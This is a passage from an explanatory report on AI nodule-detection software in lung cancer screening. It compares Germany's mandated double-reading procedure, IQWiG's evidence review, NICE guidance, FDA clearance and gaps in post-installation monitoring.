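3. If something needs an early repeat scan or a prompt diagnosis, a second radiologist from a specialised lung cancer centre reads the scan independently, again first without and then with the software.
4. The two radiologists agree on a joint assessment.

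BMUV's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Lung Cancer Screening Ordinance* (2024) explains that the first radiologist should form an opinion without the software's influence and can then use the software to find anything they overlooked. BMUV considers this combination good enough that a second radiologist need not read normal scans, which saves scarce staff.

The order catches some errors much better than others:

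| Error | Can the procedure catch it? |
|---|---|
| The first radiologist overlooks a nodule that the software marks | Yes, if the radiologist accepts the mark |
| The first radiologist and the software both miss a nodule | No, if the scan otherwise looks normal |
| The first radiologist wrongly dismisses a correct mark | No, if the scan otherwise looks normal |
| The first radiologist mistakes a vessel or scar for an actionable nodule | Yes, the second radiologist can object |
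| The first radiologist flags a benign nodule above the size limit | Rarely, because the second radiologist applies the same size rules |
| The software measures a small nodule as actionable | Only if a radiologist corrects the measurement |

Wrongly dismissed marks are a particular concern, because radiologists in reader studies often left out nodules that the software had correctly marked. The second radiologist can remove false alarms but never sees a cancer on a scan that the first one called normal:

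programme sensitivity = share of cancers the first radiologist flags × share of those the joint assessment upholds

If, hypothetically, the first radiologist flags 90% of cancers and the joint assessment confirms 98% of those, sensitivity is 88%. Even a perfect second radiologist could not raise it above 90%.

In the lung programme, a second reading can improve specificity but not sensitivity, the share of people with cancer whom the programme flags. BMUV argues that a second reading can improve both and cites Germany's breast screening programme, but there two doctors read every mammogram, so each can find cancers that the other missed.

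Extra flags also take up radiologists' time. BMUV expects about 30% of scans to need monitoring. It estimates that the first radiologist spends five minutes on each scan and that a second reading and joint assessment, when needed, take another 15 minutes of radiologists' time. If the software raised the share of flagged scans by 6.6 percentage points, the difference in positive screens between the two groups in the Seoul trial, every 1,000 scans would take another 16.5 hours. The Seoul radiologists saw the marks from the start, so the increase in Germany could be different.

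### Compulsory software with no accuracy standard

The ordinance's annex requires the software to detect nodules, measure their volume, calculate their volume doubling time and store the radiologist's assessment. It sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum number of false marks, although it does limit the scanner's rotation time to half a second.

The annex also requires lung images made with an edge-enhancing filter and smoother images for the tissue between the lungs, but it does not specify which set the software should analyse. The choice could matter a great deal, because in Mao and colleagues' test, switching to a sharp (edge-enhancing) kernel made Aview miss many more scans with nodules, mostly because it mislabelled the nodules as calcified. A German centre would need to know which kind of image its product was tested on.

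Products sold in Europe also need a CE mark, but this is a weak guarantee of accuracy. Hahn, May and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung* that manufacturers choose their own training and test data. Certification covers the performance the manufacturer claims, which may not be what a screening programme needs.

Germany's statutory health insurance has covered the screening since 1 April 2026, according to *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung mit Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie bei starken Raucherinnen und Rauchern* (2026), a guide from KBV, the national association of insurance-accredited doctors. Six weeks later, speakers at a radiology congress in Leipzig said it had started slowly. AuntMinnieEurope's *Germany's lung cancer screening is here, now the hard work starts* (2026) quotes the radiologist Jörg Barkhausen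 as calling 1 April "a virtual start date" because administrative steps were unfinished. Barkhausen also warned that CE certification doesn't guarantee performance. There were still no standard performance criteria for screening software.

The position paper by Hahn and colleagues, which Barkhausen co-wrote, had proposed a remedy in February 2025. Independent testers would run every product on the same protected set of scans. Manufacturers would hand over their software in a self-contained package and get back only the results, so they could not tune it to the test cases. The set would include real screening scans, some with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy or follow-up. To check volume measurements, it would also include physical phantoms and simulated nodules of exactly known size, inserted digitally into normal scans.

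The testers would first run the software without a radiologist correcting it, since corrections can hide its errors. They would test it again after updates and add new scans to the test set as scanner technology changed. This would answer many of the objections to public benchmarks, but the test set would be expensive to build and maintain. Hahn and colleagues suggest paying for it with public money and fees from manufacturers.

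They also recommend that both radiologists use the same software on a given case, which would prevent disagreements caused only by two products measuring differently. But if the software overestimates a nodule's volume, both radiologists will probably see the same wrong number, making the second reading less independent.

### The German assessment

About a week before the programme started, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, IQWiG, issued a preliminary report on the software. Korzeczek-Opitz, Rüttgers and colleagues (2026), in *AI-unterstützte Diagnose bei Lungenkrebs*, found no study that measured patient outcomes. They found two usable accuracy studies, both at high risk of bias: the American one by Lo and colleagues and the Korean one by Lee and colleagues. They then calculated what each study's results would mean for 100,000 people screened, of whom 1.2% have lung cancer:

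| Study | Reading | Positive results | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo | Without software | 10,755 | 776 | 9,979 |
| Lo | With software | 16,373 | 960 | 15,413 |
| Lee | Without software | 22,004 | 960 | 21,044 |
| Lee | With software | 30,261 | 720 | 29,541 |

On Lo's figures, the software finds 184 more cancers and adds 5,434 false positives, about 30 for each extra cancer. The Warwick researchers calculated 80 per extra cancer from the same study, mainly because they assumed that 0.5% of people screened have cancer. Lee's figures suggest that the software misses 240 more cancers, an estimate that depends on a single patient. Only five people in the study had cancer, and the radiologists found four of them without the software and three with it. The rise in false positives is based on far more people.

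Korzeczek-Opitz and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either benefit or harm, and that the current appeal of AI does not justify routine use. They also noted that the software cannot save time in German screening, because section 5 requires radiologists to read each scan twice. Their literature search ended in August 2025, when the Seoul trial was still running. That trial would have strengthened the evidence on extra follow-up scans but could not have shown whether the software finds more cancers.

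Germany requires doctors to use the software, although the country's assessment institute could not establish that it has a benefit. Reading scans without the software first should limit the damage if a product misses nodules, but it does much less to prevent unnecessary repeat scans.

### England's conditional permission

NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and technology, issued guidance in 2023 that is still current. Centres in the targeted lung cancer screening programme may use the software alongside a clinician's reading, provided they generate further evidence. For all other chest CT scans, whether or not the patient has symptoms of lung cancer, NICE limits the software to research.

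NICE's committee drew on the Warwick group's evidence review. Five screening studies of four products reported results per person, and nearly all found that the software raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. None compared one product with another. The reviewers found no relevant published evidence for five of the 13 products that NICE considered.

The committee did not think that screening results would apply to people scanned for other reasons. These people more often have lung diseases that produce nodule-like structures, their scans may use injected contrast, and the doctor reading the scan may not be a chest specialist. Only one study covered people with symptoms.

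In an economic model, the software also did better in screening. The model measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. According to Korzeczek-Opitz and colleagues, who examined the model, the software gained about one QALY per 125 screening scans and saved £8,778. In people with suspected lung cancer, the software lost about one QALY per 50 scans and cost an extra £5,054.

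This contrast depends heavily on the accuracy figures in the model. For screening, the modellers used the Taiwanese study by Hsu and colleagues, in which software raised both sensitivity and specificity on 57 low-dose scans. For suspected cancer, they used a Japanese study in which software lowered specificity. The model therefore assumed that software reduces false positives in screening, although it increased them in nearly all the screening studies before the committee. NICE reports that changing various assumptions did not reverse the result for screening, but it treats the model as exploratory.

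The cost-effectiveness result for suspected cancer also depends on how much surveillance distresses patients. When the modellers left out the loss in quality of life from false positives and from repeat scans of benign nodules, each QALY gained with the software cost £12,709. A patient expert told the committee that the anxiety may lessen after a reassuring repeat scan but does not disappear.

NICE wants research on how each product affects the accuracy of detecting nodules, measuring them and judging their growth, compared with a clinician alone. It also wants to know how the software changes clinical decisions and reading time. It says studies should ideally compare several products, report results per person, and consider separate results for people with lung disease, people whose family background makes subsolid nodules more likely, and more and less experienced readers. Outside screening,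 NICE also wants to know how many people with symptoms have nodules.

The committee suggests studying the software through audits before and after a centre introduces it, or through a trial that randomly assigns whole centres to use it or not. The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of scans or a deadline, so a centre could comply with a small audit that provides little evidence.

### What FDA clearance covers

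Most detection software reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning about as safe and effective for the same purpose. This generally involves testing the software alone and, in many cases, studying how radiologists read scans with and without it. Median Technologies' eyonis LCS went through both kinds of test.

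The FDA also has recommendations for companies that reuse their test scans. According to Hahn and colleagues, under guidance from 2022, a company should draw test cases at random from a larger collection, limit how often it uses each case, release only summary results from the test environment, and log who has had access. These precautions make it harder to tune a product to its test, a problem that weakened LUNA16.

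A recent example is Qure.ai's qCT Lung. *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* (Hall, 2026) reported on 30 November that the FDA had cleared it for detection and diagnosis. The software finds nodules as small as 4 mm, measures their diameter and volume, and describes their density, calcification and any spiky edges. Hall's report gives no sensitivity or false-mark rate. qCT Lung was also among the five products for which NICE's reviewers had found no relevant published evidence. The FDA can assess unpublished company data, so the product may still have been tested, but hospitals had little independent evidence for judging it.

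Clearance does not require a company to show that its software leads to earlier diagnoses or fewer deaths, or that the number of extra repeat scans is acceptable. It also does not involve testing the product on the buyer's own scanners and patients. Hahn and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 FDA-authorised AI products across medicine, which found that companies had validated fewer than a third on prospectively collected data.

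### The evidence behind the products

European certification leaves similar gaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* breaks down the 60 studies in the survey by Antonissen and colleagues, published in May 2026. Some studies fall into more than one category:

| What the studies examined | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 42 | 70% |
| Effect on the radiologist's diagnosis | 15 | 25% |
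| Technical or potential clinical performance | 13 | 22% |
| Effect on treatment decisions | 1 | 2% |
| Patient outcomes or effects on society | 0 | 0% |

Of the 16 products, 14 detect and measure both solid and subsolid nodules, and 12 assess growth. The German annex requires a volume doubling time, so at most 12 could comply. None of the 16 handles tumours inside the airways or in the walls of cysts, so radiologists have to find and assess these themselves.

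No product covered more than 75% of the tasks in Lung-RADS or the ESTI rules, but ten covered more than 75% of those in the simpler European position statement. German radiologists may notice the missing tasks, because their professional society recommends a modified version of Lung-RADS.

Kicky van Leeuwen, who co-wrote the survey, noted in a LinkedIn post summarised by AuntMinnieEurope that every German centre now has to choose a product with little guidance on what evidence is sufficient or how to test the product locally. The Netherlands is preparing to use AI in breast screening, with central validation before purchase and organised quality checks afterwards. This takes longer, but each hospital doesn't have to design its own evaluation.

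Academic research has similar weaknesses. *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI* (Das, 2026) surveyed 278 peer-reviewed studies, most of them on detecting or diagnosing existing disease. Only 28.4% tested a model on outside data, and only 20.1% checked calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual cancer rates.

Das also found that only 31 studies (11%) had a complete chain of evidence, from the patients and scans to the model, an explanation of its output, validation and a clinical result. This makes the literature on detection look worse than it is, since software can be accurate without explaining its output. Without the requirement for an explanation, 110 studies (40%) had a complete chain. Even a complete chain does not show that patients benefited.

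### Monitoring after installation

Data collected after approval could answer some of the questions that approval leaves open, but Germany plans to collect very little. According to KBV, the radiologists who read the scans first report only three numbers for the programme's evaluation: people examined, results that need monitoring and results that need diagnosis. Evaluators can use these to calculate the recall rate, which is the share of people sent for early repeat scans or further tests. They can't tell from these numbers how many of those people had cancer, how many cancers the programme missed, or what the software contributed.

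Section 5 would make it easy to collect better data on the software as a second reader, because each radiologist judges the scan before and after seeing the software's marks. If radiologists recorded both judgements, the programme could count the people sent to early follow-up because of the software. Later diagnoses would show how many of them had cancer.

A centre could measure its local false-mark rate by checking every mark on a set of consecutive scans. With 200 scans and an average of one false mark per scan, the margin of error would be about ±0.14, or somewhat more if false marks cluster in damaged lungs. The centre could compare this rate with the manufacturer's figure if both used the same definition of a false mark.

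Changes in the recall rate are harder to detect. From the second year, a first radiologist in Germany must read at least 200 screening scans a year. With 200 scans and a true recall rate of 15%, chance could move one year's figure by about 5 percentage points either way, and the difference between two years by about 7. A radiologist who reads only the minimum could therefore easily miss an increase as large as the one in Seoul. To detect it, the programme would have to combine results from many centres, separately for each product.

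Measuring how often cancers are missed takes even more data. If a radiologist reads scans from 200 people a year, about 2.4 of them would have lung cancer at IQWiG's assumed rate. At a 10% miss rate, the radiologist would miss roughly one cancer every four years. A programme would need to link its records to a cancer registry and re-examine the earlier scans of people diagnosed after a normal result. If the tumour was visible, the programme should also check whether the software had marked it. An unmarked tumour may call for a change to the software or its threshold. If the radiologist dismissed a correct mark, the problem has more to do with training.

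Software updates can change any of these rates. A centre can check for this most directly by keeping a fixed set of local scans and running the old and new versions on it before switching. Since the scans are identical, any difference comes from the software. The centre should count the nodules gained, the nodules lost and those that cross a size limit, because averages can stay the same even when these changes occur.

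Centres would also need to retest the software after changing scanner settings, since Soliman found that the reconstruction kernel alone could move a nodule's measured size across a limit. According to BMUV, Germany's radiation protection office will check at least every five years whether the science behind the screening rules has advanced, but a faulty update would need to be detected within weeks.
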